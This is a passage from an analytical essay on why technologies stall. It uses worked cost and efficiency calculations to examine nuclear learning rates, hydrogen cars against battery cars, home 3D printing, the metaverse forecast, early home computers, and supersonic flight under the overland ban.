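Jessika Trancik, who led the 2020 nuclear study, partly credits standardised factory production for the roughly 95 per cent fall in the cost of solar panels and lithium-ion batteries. In MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.*, she suggests making large construction projects more like manufacturing.

Solar panel factories have the advantage of repetition. If the average panel produces 500 watts, manufacturers shipped about 1.4 billion panels in 2025. An engineer can change one step on a production line, compare thousands of panels made before and after, and keep the change if it works. A failed experiment wastes panels worth about $45 each. The 107 American reactors, by contrast, amount to fewer than seven doublings from the first. A reactor builder may wait ten years to find out whether a change saved money,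 and by then the crew has moved on and the next site has different ground, suppliers and rules.

Small units are also easier to sell while they are still expensive, so early sales of solar panels, like those of computer chips, could help pay for improvements. A customer can buy a few watts of solar power for a remote building, but a conventional nuclear plant has to be bought whole.

This explanation has limits. The AP1000 reactor used prefabricated steel-plate sections to move work off the site, but steel construction was no faster on average. Crews still had to weld the sections together and install pipes and cables, and the sections needed extra quality checks.

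Supporters of small modular reactors, which would arrive largely complete from a factory, expect learning rates of up to about 10 per cent. But the industry originally moved to large reactors because small ones cost too much per kilowatt. If the first small reactor costs twice as much per kilowatt as a large one, the manufacturer would have to build about 96 to match the large reactor's cost at a 10 per cent learning rate, or nine at 20 per cent. A company may never find out which rate applies if it cannot sell the first few dozen at a high price.

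Solar panels are also less dangerous than nuclear reactors, whose failure can force a city to evacuate, so regulators can let panel manufacturers experiment much more freely. Comparing the two technologies therefore cannot show how much of the difference in their cost trends comes from the size of the units and how much from the danger. For a new technology, a learning rate measured over several doublings of cumulative production is better evidence that costs will fall than the fact that it is made in a factory.

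### Where nuclear power ended up

Nuclear power stalled in the United States, though at a scale too large for "niche" to describe it well. In 2019 it supplied about 20 per cent of American electricity and half of the country's low-carbon electricity. It provides a little under a tenth of the world's electricity and most of France's. But it never became the cheap source of energy for every purpose that Strauss had imagined. Officials had once expected American capacity to grow by almost 700 gigawatts between 1990 and 2000, but it fell slightly.

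Interest in nuclear power has revived in 2025 and 2026. President Trump signed orders in May 2025 that aim to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 to 400 gigawatts by 2050, and technology companies have agreed to buy nuclear electricity for their data centres. Even 400 gigawatts in 2050 would be less than half of the lowest 1972 forecast for 2000. The new contracts are evidence of demand, but they do not show that reactors are getting cheaper. Better evidence would be one company building the same design repeatedly, with the fourth and eighth plants costing less than the first.

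## Checking what people would use instead: hydrogen cars, home 3D printers and the metaverse

A technology can work well, get cheaper every year and still stall because people have something better. Forecasters tend to compare it with whatever is on sale when they write, but customers compare it with the best alternative on sale when it reaches them, which has usually improved by then.

Suppose a new product costs r times as much as the one it would replace. Its cost falls by a fraction g each year, and the old product's cost falls by a fraction h. If g is larger than h, the new product catches up after n years, where

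n = ln r ÷ ln[(1 − h)/(1 − g)]

A new product that starts at twice the old product's price and gets 10 per cent cheaper each year takes about seven years to match that price if it stays the same. It takes about 13 years if the old product gets 5 per cent cheaper each year. If both get 10 per cent cheaper each year, the new product always costs twice as much, even though its makers can truthfully report progress every year.

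### The hydrogen programme of 2003

A fuel-cell car carries compressed hydrogen and combines it with oxygen from the air to make electricity for its motor. Its exhaust is water. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that the first car driven by a child born that day "could be powered by hydrogen, and pollution-free" (U.S. Department of Energy, *Hydrogen, Fuel Cells, and Infrastructure Technologies FY 2003 Progress Report*, 2003). The White House (2003) proposed $720 million of new money over five years, or $1.7 billion including an existing vehicle programme. In a speech the following week, Bush said that hydrogen could cut American demand for oil by more than 11 million barrels a day by 2040, according to the White House text. *Bush Supports Hydrogen Fuel Cell Technology* (Shepard, 2003) reported that the plan was to move fuel-cell cars from the laboratory to showrooms within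 20 years.

Toyota began selling a hydrogen fuel-cell car, the Mirai, in Japan at the end of 2014 and in California in 2015, so a child born in January 2003 could have learned to drive in one. But in the later speech, Bush went further than "could" and said the idea was that the child "will be driving" a hydrogen car as a first car. That child is now 23. Drivers worldwide bought just over 7,000 fuel-cell cars in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's annual survey, *Global Hydrogen Review 2026*.

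The choice of hydrogen looked sensible in 2003. General Motors had begun leasing a battery car, the EV1, to American drivers in 1996, but by 2003 it was taking the cars back and crushing most of them. The first version went less than 100 miles on a charge and took hours to recharge. Fuel cells promised the range of a petrol car and a refill in minutes, so anyone comparing the two would probably have backed fuel cells too.

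### Stations without cars and cars without stations

Hydrogen is a good fit for Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, in which suppliers and users wait for each other. At the end of 2025 the world had about 130,000 fuel-cell vehicles of all kinds, according to the IEA, and just over 1,300 hydrogen stations, or about 100 vehicles per station.

That is too few to pay for a station. Building one in Japan costs around 500 million yen, or $3.3 million, according to 32cars.ru (2026), a motoring news site. If the station lasts 15 years, construction alone costs $220,000 a year. A car that travels 12,000 kilometres a year uses roughly 120 kilograms of hydrogen, so the drivers of 100 cars would have to pay about $18 a kilogram to cover construction, on top of the cost of making and delivering the fuel. With 1,000 cars, the figure drops below $2. The Chinese government is aiming for a pump price of about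 $3.50 a kilogram. A station therefore needs many hundreds of regular customers before it can charge a price that would attract drivers.

Japan had planned 320 hydrogen stations but has 149, according to 32cars.ru. That is a tenth fewer than five years ago, and about 70 per cent of them close by 5 p.m. One Tokyo operator refuels five buses a day and needs ten to break even. In Europe, the number of stations fell below 170 in 2025. European Union law requires enough stations to cover the main roads and large cities, which would take 400 to 500. Officials wrote that law assuming Europe would have more than 300,000 fuel-cell vehicles by 2030. Toyota and Hyundai sold 566 fuel-cell cars there in 2025, according to ecomento's *Globaler Brennstoffzellen-Elektrofahrzeug-Markt (FCEV) wächst 2025 um 24,4 Prozent* (2026).

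Drivers who buy a hydrogen car also risk finding their station out of fuel. The IEA reports that a supply shortage that began in February 2026 put nearly 60 per cent of California's hydrogen stations out of action.

Governments have tried to break the deadlock with subsidies. South Korea's programme for 2026 offers $390 million to put about 8,000 fuel-cell vehicles on the road, an average of about $49,000 each, though 1,800 of them are buses. Subsidies like these do sell vehicles, and Korean sales of fuel-cell cars more than doubled in 2025, when Hyundai also brought out a new model. But world sales of all fuel-cell vehicles that year were 16,011, below the 2022 peak of 20,704, according to El Español's *China y Corea impulsan las ventas mundiales de vehículos con pila* (2026). China and South Korea accounted for nine in ten of those sales, but Chinese buyers wanted trucks and buses and bought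 only five fuel-cell cars all year.

Toyota sold 1,168 fuel-cell cars that year, 39 per cent fewer than in 2024. It still updated the Mirai for 2027, partly to collect data for commercial vehicles, according to *Is the 2027 Toyota Mirai the last chance for hydrogen?* (Heptinstall, 2026).

### From the power station to the wheel

Drivers might put up with scarce filling stations if hydrogen made driving much cheaper, but driving on hydrogen takes more than twice as much electricity as driving on a battery.

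To make hydrogen without fossil fuels, a plant uses electricity to split water. Pumps then compress the gas, trucks or pipes deliver it, and the fuel cell turns it back into electricity. Each step loses energy. In round figures, splitting the water keeps 75 per cent of the energy, compression and delivery keep 90 per cent of what remains, the fuel cell 55 per cent and the motor 90 per cent. Multiplying these gives

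0.75 × 0.90 × 0.55 × 0.90 ≈ 0.33

so about a third of the original electricity moves the car. For a battery car, the grid delivers about 95 per cent, the charger and battery return 90 per cent of that, and the motor uses 90 per cent:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

The totals agree with estimates by Transport & Environment, a campaign group that favours battery cars. CleanTechnica's *Why Battery Electric Vehicles Beat Hydrogen Electric Vehicles Without Breaking A Sweat* (2021) presents the group's figures, in which the hydrogen car loses 67 per cent of the electricity and the battery car loses 23 per cent, making them 33 and 77 per cent efficient. *What kind of juice?*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, gives lower efficiencies of 25 per cent for hydrogen cars and 60 per cent for battery cars, but the ratio is almost the same.

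If a car needs 15 kilowatt-hours at the wheels to travel 100 kilometres, a battery car uses about 19 kilowatt-hours from the power station and a hydrogen car about 45. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs roughly $2 for the battery car and $4.50 for the hydrogen car. The hydrogen driver must also help pay for the electrolysis plant and the filling station.

Transport & Environment expects the efficiency of hydrogen cars to improve more than that of battery cars by 2050, reaching 42 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for battery cars. Hydrogen cars would still need almost twice as much electricity.

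A fuel can succeed despite low efficiency. Petrol cars waste most of their energy, but people have driven them for a century because petrol was cheap and easy to carry. Producers could also make hydrogen from surplus electricity on windy days and store it for months. But a plant that runs only on windy days must spread its construction cost over less hydrogen. And only about 1 million of the more than 100 million tonnes of hydrogen that the world used in 2025 came from low-emission sources.

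### Why battery cars got past the charger problem

Battery cars were at first just as expensive and unfamiliar as hydrogen cars, and they also needed somewhere to refuel. In 2025 people bought more than 20 million electric cars, a quarter of all new cars sold, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. About 65 per cent of those ran on batteries alone, and the rest also had an engine.

| In 2025 | Hydrogen | Battery |
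|---|---|---|
| New cars sold | just over 7,000 | about 13 million |
| Places to refuel or charge | over 1,300 stations | over 7 million public and 43 million private charging points |
| Share of electricity that moves the car | about 33% | about 77% |

One station can serve far more vehicles in a day than one charging point can, so the second row exaggerates the difference. The private charging points matter most. Electricity companies had already run wires to nearly every house, and other customers had paid for them. The first person in a town to buy a battery car could charge it at home for daily driving, but a hydrogen car was unusable without a station. According to the IEA, owners of electric cars still do almost 75 per cent of their charging at home or at work, and only 10 per cent at public fast chargers.

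The public charging network could therefore grow with the number of cars. Companies and governments added nearly 1.8 million public charging points in 2025, which kept the ratio at about 11 electric vehicles per point. They could add points one at a time, without raising millions of dollars for a station before any customers came.

Batteries also had a larger market outside cars than fuel cells did. Sales of camcorders, laptops and phones paid for years of improvement in lithium-ion cells before carmakers used them. Battery prices then fell along a learning curve as production grew. The IEA credits large-scale production and better technology for the especially fast decline in China.

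Subsidies complicate the comparison. China, Norway and many other countries supported battery cars heavily, and when American tax credits ended in September 2025, electric car sales over the next three months were 45 per cent lower than a year earlier. Without such support, battery cars would have spread more slowly. But governments also subsidised hydrogen cars, and subsidies alone did not create a market for them.

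The charger problem also remains for people who cannot charge at home. Public fast charging can cost up to 240 per cent more than household electricity, so a driver who relied on it entirely would pay more than the owner of a petrol car. In Japan, where many people live in apartments without private parking, electric cars made up less than 3 per cent of sales in 2025.

The main advantage of hydrogen cars over battery cars, quick refilling, has shrunk. A suitable battery car can gain almost 180 kilometres of range in 15 minutes on a 150-kilowatt charger. The Chinese carmaker BYD has unveiled chargers ten times as powerful. Only about 30 per cent of battery cars on the road can benefit from the fastest chargers, but that share should rise as people replace older cars.

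Volkswagen concluded that for passenger cars "practically nothing speaks in favour of hydrogen", as quoted in The Conversation, though it had already chosen batteries and so had a commercial interest in saying this. Even Toyota is now putting more of its hydrogen effort into trucks and buses, where long distances and heavy loads make batteries less convenient. China has more than 95 per cent of the world's 35,000 fuel-cell trucks, but it has over 25 times as many battery trucks. The IEA expects the total number of fuel-cell vehicles to almost triple by 2030 under current policies, so hydrogen may keep a niche in heavy transport.

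In 2025 electric cars reduced the world's oil use by 1.2 million barrels a day. Battery cars have therefore started to cut oil use as Bush wanted hydrogen to, though by much less than he imagined for 2040. In *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026), the IEA expects battery cars and plug-in hybrids to make up 29 per cent of new car sales that year.

### Printing a colander

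Home 3D printers could run from an ordinary socket, but they had to compete with shops. A typical home machine melts a plastic thread and builds an object from it in thin layers. In his 2012 book *Makers*, Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, announced a new industrial revolution based on such machines. In February 2013 President Obama said that 3D printing could "revolutionize the way we make almost everything", nearly the same words as the White House report on nanotechnology had used in 2000. Four months later Stratasys, which made industrial printers, agreed to buy the home-printer company MakerBot for about $400 million in shares. By the end of 2015 Stratasys's rival 3D Systems had stopped making its own home printer, the Cube.

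Suppose someone wants a plastic colander that weighs 150 grams and costs $5 in a shop. The table compares buying it with printing it on a machine like MakerBot's 2013 model, which cost about $2,200, and on a cheap recent one. It assumes the owner prints 100 such objects before replacing the printer. The old machine prints 15 grams an hour with plastic that costs $50 a kilogram, and the new one prints 50 grams an hour with plastic that costs $20 a kilogram. These are round figures for illustration.

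| | Printer of 2013 | Recent cheap printer | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the machine's price | $22.00 | $3.00 | none |
| Plastic | $7.50 | $3.00 | none |
| Total cost | $29.50 | $6.00 | $5.00 |
| Printing time | 10 hours | 3 hours | none |

In 2013, printing ordinary household goods at home made no sense. With recent machines, it costs only slightly more than buying them, if the owner prints enough. Someone who prints only ten objects on a $300 printer pays $30 per object for the machine alone. The owner also has to find or draw a design, and sometimes has to throw away a failed print. The most popular printing plastic softens at about 60 degrees Celsius, so a colander made from it would soften in boiling water.

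Better printers have attracted many more buyers since 2013. Bambu Lab, a Chinese company whose machines are popular with hobbyists, forecasts revenue of more than €1 billion, according to Formnext's *Uneven growth in a maturing industry*. If all of that came from printers sold at €500 each, the company would sell about two million a year, in a world with more than two billion households. Owners print models, toys, tool holders and replacements for parts that no shop sells. The printer is often the best option for these, but household goods in general still come from factories.

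3D printing as a whole is also small beside the rest of manufacturing. Its revenue was $24.2 billion in 2025, according to Wohlers Associates' *New Wohlers Report 2026 Values Additive Manufacturing Market at $24.2B* (2026). Another firm's figure, in *3D Printing Market Hits $16B in 2025 as Growth Picks Up Again*, is a third lower. Factories worldwide add roughly $16 trillion of value a year, so 3D printing's revenue equals about 0.10 to 0.15 per cent of that. The comparison is rough because a carmaker that prints its own parts adds to the industry's revenue only when it buys printers, plastic or software. Revenue grew by about 11 per cent in 2025, down from more than 20 per cent a year before the pandemic.

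Printing services account for 48 per cent of the larger figure and machines for only 26 per cent, according to ASTM International (2026), the standards body that publishes the Wohlers report. Paying someone with a better machine is another alternative to owning a printer, and many customers who want a printed part evidently prefer it.

### Why ears and teeth were different

Factories make most plastic goods by squeezing melted plastic into a metal mould. The mould is expensive, but each object made in it costs very little. If the mould costs F, each object then costs c, and printing one costs p, the factory is cheaper once it makes more than

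n = F ÷ (p − c)

identical objects. With a $20,000 mould, 50 cents for each colander and $6 to print one, the factory wins after about 3,600 colanders. If it makes a million, the mould adds only 2 cents to the cost of each.

The shell of an in-ear hearing aid has to fit one person's ear. Before 3D printing, a technician took an impression of the ear and shaped the shell by hand, which was slow and depended on skill. Manufacturers didn't use $20,000 moulds, because each would have made only one shell, so printing had to improve on handwork. With printing, a manufacturer could scan the impression, adjust the shape on a computer and print dozens of different shells together. The price of the plastic hardly mattered, because the shells are tiny and hearing aids sell for hundreds or thousands of dollars. By the mid-2010s manufacturers were printing nearly all custom shells.

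Dental aligners, the clear plastic trays that straighten teeth, suit printing for the same reason. A patient may wear dozens in turn, each slightly different from the last and useless to anyone else. The manufacturer usually prints a model of the teeth for each stage and forms a sheet of plastic over it. Few patients would say they own a 3D-printed product, so this is a case of absorption.

In 2013 it was already clear that 3D printing would be valuable when customers need different shapes, because printing a thousand different objects cost about the same as printing a thousand identical ones. For household items such as colanders, most people are happy with the same design as their neighbours.

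### An hour a day in the metaverse

In February 2022 Gartner, the firm behind the hype cycle, predicted that by 2026 a quarter of all people, or roughly 2 billion, would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse. They would use it for work, shopping, education, socializing or entertainment.

The forecast gave a date and a number, but its subject was vague. According to Campus Technology's *By 2026, 1 in 4 People Will Spend at Least 1 Hour* (2022), Gartner defined the metaverse as a shared virtual space "accessible through any type of device". If scrolling through social media on a phone counted, the forecast was probably true before Gartner made it. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reports 3.64 billion daily users of its apps. But in its announcement, Gartner said that activities involving virtual classrooms and digital land, which then took place in separate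 environments, would eventually move into a single one. No such environment exists, so by that description the forecast failed.

A more generous test gives the same result. Roblox, where people play games built by other users, is one of the most popular services called a metaverse. It reported about 150 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025. Even if all of them stayed for an hour, less than 2 per cent of the world's population would be spending an hour a day there.

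Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to show its commitment to the metaverse, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said could be worth trillions by 2030. Reality Labs, its division for headsets and smart glasses, had lost about $80 billion by the end of 2025, according to *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (Sims, 2026). Meta then cut hundreds of jobs there and limited work on Horizon Worlds, its main virtual-reality app, to basic maintenance. *Meta’s Reality Labs loses $4.62B as revenue outlook falls short* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the division lost another $4.62 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $431 million. Meta expects it to lose $18 billion to $19 billion over the whole year, which would bring its total losses close to $100 billion.

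The losses are an imperfect measure of demand, because they include research on future products and the cost of smart glasses, which are selling well. Revenue better shows how few headsets people buy. Reality Labs took in about $1.28 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If all of it had come from $300 headsets, that would be about 4.3 million headsets. People still use headsets from earlier years, but not nearly enough to approach 2 billion users.

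The metaverse's strongest competitor was the phone. Two friends who want to meet in virtual reality each need a headset, a charged battery and some clear floor, whereas a video call needs only the phones they already carry. Gartner also made its forecast after two years of pandemic restrictions, when many people could not easily meet in person. Offices, schools and bars then reopened, so the best alternative to a virtual meeting, meeting in person, became much easier without any new technology.

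Zuckerberg would call this a delay. *Meta 调整 VR 硬件优先级* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he told investors in October 2026 that Meta would put AI first but had not given up on virtual reality, and that a new headset for professionals and wealthier consumers is due in spring 2027. Headset sales fell in the third quarter while sales of AI smart glasses grew. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* reports that he also expects Reality Labs to move "towards profitability". If it does, the glasses will probably be the main reason. They add a camera, headphones and an AI assistant to something many people already wear, and people can keep using their phones.

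### Home computers before the web

Asking what people would use instead would have given the wrong answer about home computers. In 1969 an American department store's catalogue offered a $10,600 Honeywell "Kitchen Computer" that could store recipes, and there is no record that anyone bought one. When Apple, Commodore and Tandy brought out much cheaper machines in 1977, promoters still suggested using them for recipes, household accounts and address lists, for which a notebook worked well. Games were the most convincing use, but a games console cost less.

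The market then looked as if it had stalled. Texas Instruments cut the price of its home computer from $525 in 1981 to under $100 in 1983, and left the business that autumn with heavy losses. In 1984 only about 8 per cent of American households had a computer. The share had risen to 23 per cent by 1993 and passed half in 2000.

Much of the early growth started in offices. Spreadsheets could recalculate a budget in seconds, and word processors let people correct a page without retyping it, so companies had good reasons to buy computers whether or not people found uses for them at home. Their spending paid for faster chips and better software, and computers improved much faster than typewriters did. People who used a computer at work could then buy a compatible one for home, bring files back on a disk, and use the same home computer for letters or school essays.

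The internet then gave households a reason to own a computer, one that hardly anyone had suggested in 1977. Email, the web and online shopping replaced letters, reference books and catalogues all at once, and each became more useful as more people and shops went online. People who already had a computer needed only a modem and some software to start, because the machine could do jobs its designers had not thought of.

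The three stalled technologies differ in how likely they are to be rescued by an unforeseen use. Such a use is hard to imagine for a hydrogen car, which carries people from one place to another, as battery cars already do. A 3D printer can make any shape someone designs, but only from a few materials and within the size of the machine. A virtual-reality headset runs software, as home computers did, so it has the best chance of a new use that phones cannot match. But in 1984 offices were already buying computers in large numbers for work that typewriters and calculators did badly, and headsets have no comparable market yet.

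## Checking side effects and law: supersonic passenger flight

A technology can also stall because it harms people who don't use it. A supersonic airliner can halve the time it takes to cross an ocean, but people underneath hear a loud boom along its whole route. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over its land. The aircraft had serious economic problems before the ban, though some supporters of supersonic flight blame the ban for the technology's failure.

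### Forecasts of a supersonic fleet

In 1967, forecasters told a conference of the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, to expect a market for 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978. According to FlightGlobal, British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, expected to sell "at least 250" of them.

American officials were just as optimistic. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, part of a 1980 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a series of studies commissioned by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). These studies raised the market forecast from between 25 and 125 aircraft to 500, and eventually to more than 800. *The Supersonic Transport*, by FAA officials Powers and Power, describes a potential market of up to 1,200.

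Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, about 1 per cent of the 1967 market forecast. British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, bought nine at $80 million each and were given the rest. Early British estimates had put the development cost of such an aircraft at $165 million to $265 million, but Concorde cost $3.25 billion to develop. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year.

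### Why flying faster than sound takes so much fuel

In level flight, an aircraft's lift equals its weight and its engines' thrust equals its drag, so the ratio of lift to drag is the weight each unit of thrust can support. Below the speed of sound, pressure changes travel ahead of the aircraft, and the air starts to move aside before it arrives. Above that speed, pressure changes can't get ahead of the aircraft, and shock waves form. The engines have to supply the energy in those waves, and engineers call the extra resistance wave drag.

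The fuel energy E needed to carry a weight W over a distance d is roughly

E = W × d ÷ (L/D × η)

where L/D is the ratio of lift to drag and η is the share of the fuel's energy that the engines turn into useful work. Jet engines are more efficient at high speed, which made up for some of Concorde's drag. The table gives round figures, with the last one for the wide-body jet calculated from the typical fuel use in *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*.

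| | Concorde | Wide-body jet of the 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of lift to drag when cruising | 7 | 17 |
| Engine efficiency when cruising | 40% | 33% |
| Take-off weight per seat | 1.85 tonnes | 0.9 tonnes |
| Fuel per seat, London to New York | 750 kg | 200 kg |

Concorde needed about twice as much fuel to carry each tonne, and it weighed about twice as much per seat, partly because fuel made up half of its take-off weight. It therefore used nearly four times as much fuel per seat. In its early years, just over half its seats were empty on average, although the New York flights were much fuller.

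### The boom

An aircraft makes a sonic boom for as long as it flies supersonically, not just when it passes the speed of sound. Its shock waves merge into two, one at the nose and one at the tail, which sweep across the ground as it flies. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the American programme, describes the area affected as a "boom carpet" tens of miles wide.

If the boom carpet is 50 miles wide, the boom from a flight between New York and Los Angeles covers about 120,000 square miles. At the average population density of the mainland United States in 1970, about 8 million people would hear the boom from an aircraft carrying at most 300 passengers.

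Engineers measure a sonic boom by the sudden rise in air pressure on the ground, in pounds per square foot. Flying higher weakens the boom, but a heavier aircraft makes it stronger. Limiting the boom therefore conflicted with making money, because a larger aircraft can carry more paying passengers. President Kennedy's 1963 proposal for an American supersonic airliner called for a weight of 350,000 pounds and a boom of less than 1.5 pounds per square foot while cruising. By the late 1960s, Boeing's design had grown to 750,000 pounds, with an expected boom of 2 pounds per square foot while cruising and 3.5 while accelerating. An official told the *New York Times* that the programme was "all-out for economics now".

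### Eight booms a day in Oklahoma City

In 1964 the FAA tested how well the public would tolerate sonic booms. Oklahoma City was a favourable place for the test. One in four jobs there was in aircraft manufacturing, and the local Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate the city's selection, according to Slate (2014). From February to July, fighter planes flew over the city eight times a day, for 1,253 flights in all. Their booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot of overpressure.

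Residents made 655 complaints in the first week and more than 15,000 by the end. Almost 5,000 people filed claims for broken glass and plaster, and the government paid $218,000. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports a survey of nearly 3,000 residents, who were each questioned three times. At the end, 73 per cent thought they could learn to live with the booms.

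Twenty-seven per cent of a city of 300,000 is about 80,000 people, and the planned airliner's boom would have been considerably stronger. Supporters could nonetheless call the result a success, and in 1968 the head of the American programme was still predicting that people would come to accept the boom. The complaints about damage are harder to interpret, because Powers and Power note that the test houses suffered no significant damage. In a separate test in New Mexico, 680 booms of 5 pounds per square foot caused no new cracks in plaster. Some Oklahoma residents may therefore have blamed the booms for cracks that were already there.

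### From cancellation to the ban

The American project was in economic trouble from the start. The market estimates in Kennedy's proposal came from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that there was "no economic justification" for the programme. Kennedy went ahead anyway, because Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde and the airline Pan American had taken options to buy six of them.

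In 1969 President Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner programme. One was by a government committee, whose environment panel concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable. Its economics panel doubted that the aircraft could compete with subsonic jets. The other review, by outside technical experts, recommended ending the programme. Nixon continued it, but his transportation secretary promised that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over the United States. Congress stopped the funding in 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion.

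Two years later, the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over land without special permission, however quiet they were. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and that the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was limited. A speed limit was much easier to enforce than a limit on boom levels.

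### How losing routes raises the price

A ban on overland flights reduces the number of aircraft that airlines can use. The manufacturer must then recover its development costs from fewer sales, and it gains less production experience.

Suppose a manufacturer spends $3.25 billion on development, as Concorde's makers did. The first aircraft costs $150 million to build, and the learning rate is 20 per cent. The manufacturer could sell 500 aircraft if they could fly anywhere, but only 200 if they had to stay over water. The last row uses the number of Concordes that entered service.

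| Aircraft sold | Development cost per aircraft | Average production cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $6.5 million | $30 million | $36 million |
| 200 | $16 million | $40 million | $56 million |
| 14 | $232 million | $87 million | $319 million |

Losing the overland routes makes each aircraft about 55 per cent more expensive. Some airlines will then buy fewer or none, which raises the cost again.

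### Law or economics

In a 2016 paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, Dourado and Hammond treat the ban as the main barrier and point out that the technology to fly from New York to Los Angeles in about two hours already exists. An essay from the Niskanen Center, another American think tank, adds that manufacturers need overland routes to benefit from the learning curve. It attributes the earlier failures to governments designing aircraft with little feedback from the market, and cites at least seven studies that found strong demand for supersonic business jets. The point about the learning curve is sound, but forecasts of demand for supersonic aircraft have been very unreliable.

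The best argument against the ban is that it limited speed instead of noise. A company that invented a quiet supersonic aircraft still could not have sold it for overland flights, so the law removed much of the reward for solving the problem it was meant to address.

Those who blame economics can point to the route from London to New York. It had many wealthy travellers, and the American ban barely affected it because it is almost entirely over water. Yet only the British and French state airlines bought Concorde. Pan American gave up its options in January 1973, shortly before the ban took effect. The timing isn't conclusive, because airlines already had good reason to expect a ban, but by then they could also compare Concorde with the much cheaper Boeing 747.

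Selling more aircraft would not have reduced the fuel each one burned. In the example above, the ban adds $20 million to the price of an aircraft. Spread over 15 years of 700 flights a year with 100 seats, that is about $19 per seat on each flight, before interest. Concorde's extra 550 kilograms of fuel per seat would have cost about $22 at the early 1970s price of roughly 4 cents a kilogram. By 1980 fuel cost around 30 cents a kilogram, which raised the cost of the extra fuel to about $165. On these assumptions, the ban and the extra fuel added similar amounts to the cost of a seat at first, but the fuel added much more after oil prices rose.

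Economics therefore explains most of the failure of the 1960s designs. The ban probably did more harm later, when it discouraged companies from trying smaller, quieter designs. Even so, *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* estimated in 1980, with the ban in force, that a successful new supersonic airliner could sell about 400 aircraft by 2010, but no manufacturer built one.

### Lifting the ban

President Trump's June 2025 order offers a partial test. It directed the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December 2025, according to The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the agency did not publish a proposal until July 2026. The ban stays in force until the FAA adopts a final rule to replace it.

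The proposal would allow supersonic flight over land if the boom's pressure at ground level stays at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a twelfth of the average in Oklahoma City. Pilots can meet this limit by flying only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the surface, so in the right weather the shock waves bend back upwards before reaching the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American company, demonstrated the technique with a small test aircraft in February 2025.

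The low speed limits the benefit. Ignoring wind, take-off and landing, the 2,450-mile flight from New York to Los Angeles takes about 4.4 hours at 0.85 times the speed of sound, a typical speed for a long-range jet. It would take 3.1 hours at 1.2 times the speed of sound, which is possible without an audible boom only in favourable conditions, and 2.2 hours at 1.7 times, the planned cruising speed of Boom's airliner, Overture. The new rule would therefore allow a little over half of Overture's time saving.

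Overture would carry 60 to 80 passengers at fares similar to business class. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports that Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders, but Boom was already announcing that total before Trump's executive order. Rolls-Royce stopped working on the engine in 2022, and three other large engine makers were not interested, so Boom is developing its own. It first ran the engine's core in November 2026. United Airlines' chief executive said in October that the aircraft would miss its 2029 target, and Boom's founder then conceded that it might be a year or two late.

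Boom plans to help pay for its airliner by selling a version of the engine to generate electricity for data centres. That gives it a product to sell before the airliner is finished, which the designers of molecular assemblers lacked. However, the first customer for the generating engine cancelled a $1.25 billion order in September.

NASA's experimental X-59 instead relies on a long, thin shape, which should keep the shock waves from merging so that people on the ground hear a soft thump. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA (2026), and had reached 1.53 times the speed of sound by September. El Cronista's *NASA’s experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026) reports that the noise tests were still to come. After those, NASA plans to fly it over American communities and ask residents what they think. The FAA's proposal would not help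 an airliner built this way if its thump exceeded the limit of 0.11 pounds.

The test is inconclusive so far, because the engine makers turned Boom down while the ban was in force, and either the law or the economics could explain that. If one of them returned after a final rule, or airlines placed many new firm orders, that would be good evidence that the law had been holding the technology back. If the rule changed and neither happened, economics would be the likelier obstacle.

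### Why subsonic jets became ordinary

Subsonic jets also faced noise complaints and regulation. The FAA limited their noise during take-off and landing, then tightened the limits in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights* reports that the commercial fleet is considered 75 per cent quieter than in the 1970s. Over the same period, flying became far more common.

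Much of the improvement came from engines with a large fan at the front, which push a lot of air backwards slowly instead of a little air quickly. Jet noise rises with roughly the eighth power of the exhaust's speed, so slowing the exhaust by 10 per cent cuts the sound energy by more than half. The same change saves fuel, so airlines had a commercial reason as well as a regulatory one to buy quieter engines.

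Supersonic aircraft were harder to make quiet. A wide fan reduces engine noise but adds a lot of drag at high speed, and making the aircraft lighter to soften the boom leaves room for fewer passengers. For Boeing's supersonic airliner, officials rejected a relatively quiet engine and chose one that would have been much louder beside the runway than any existing jet.

Noise from subsonic jets is concentrated around airports, where authorities can restrict night flights, insulate houses or buy them. Sonic booms affect people along the route, and an airline cannot compensate everyone between New York and Los Angeles. As with nuclear plants, the rules addressed a real harm. The FAA was not always hostile to supersonic aircraft, and when it set airport noise limits for them in 1978, it exempted the existing Concordes.

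## Checking reliability outside demonstrations: expert systems and driverless cars

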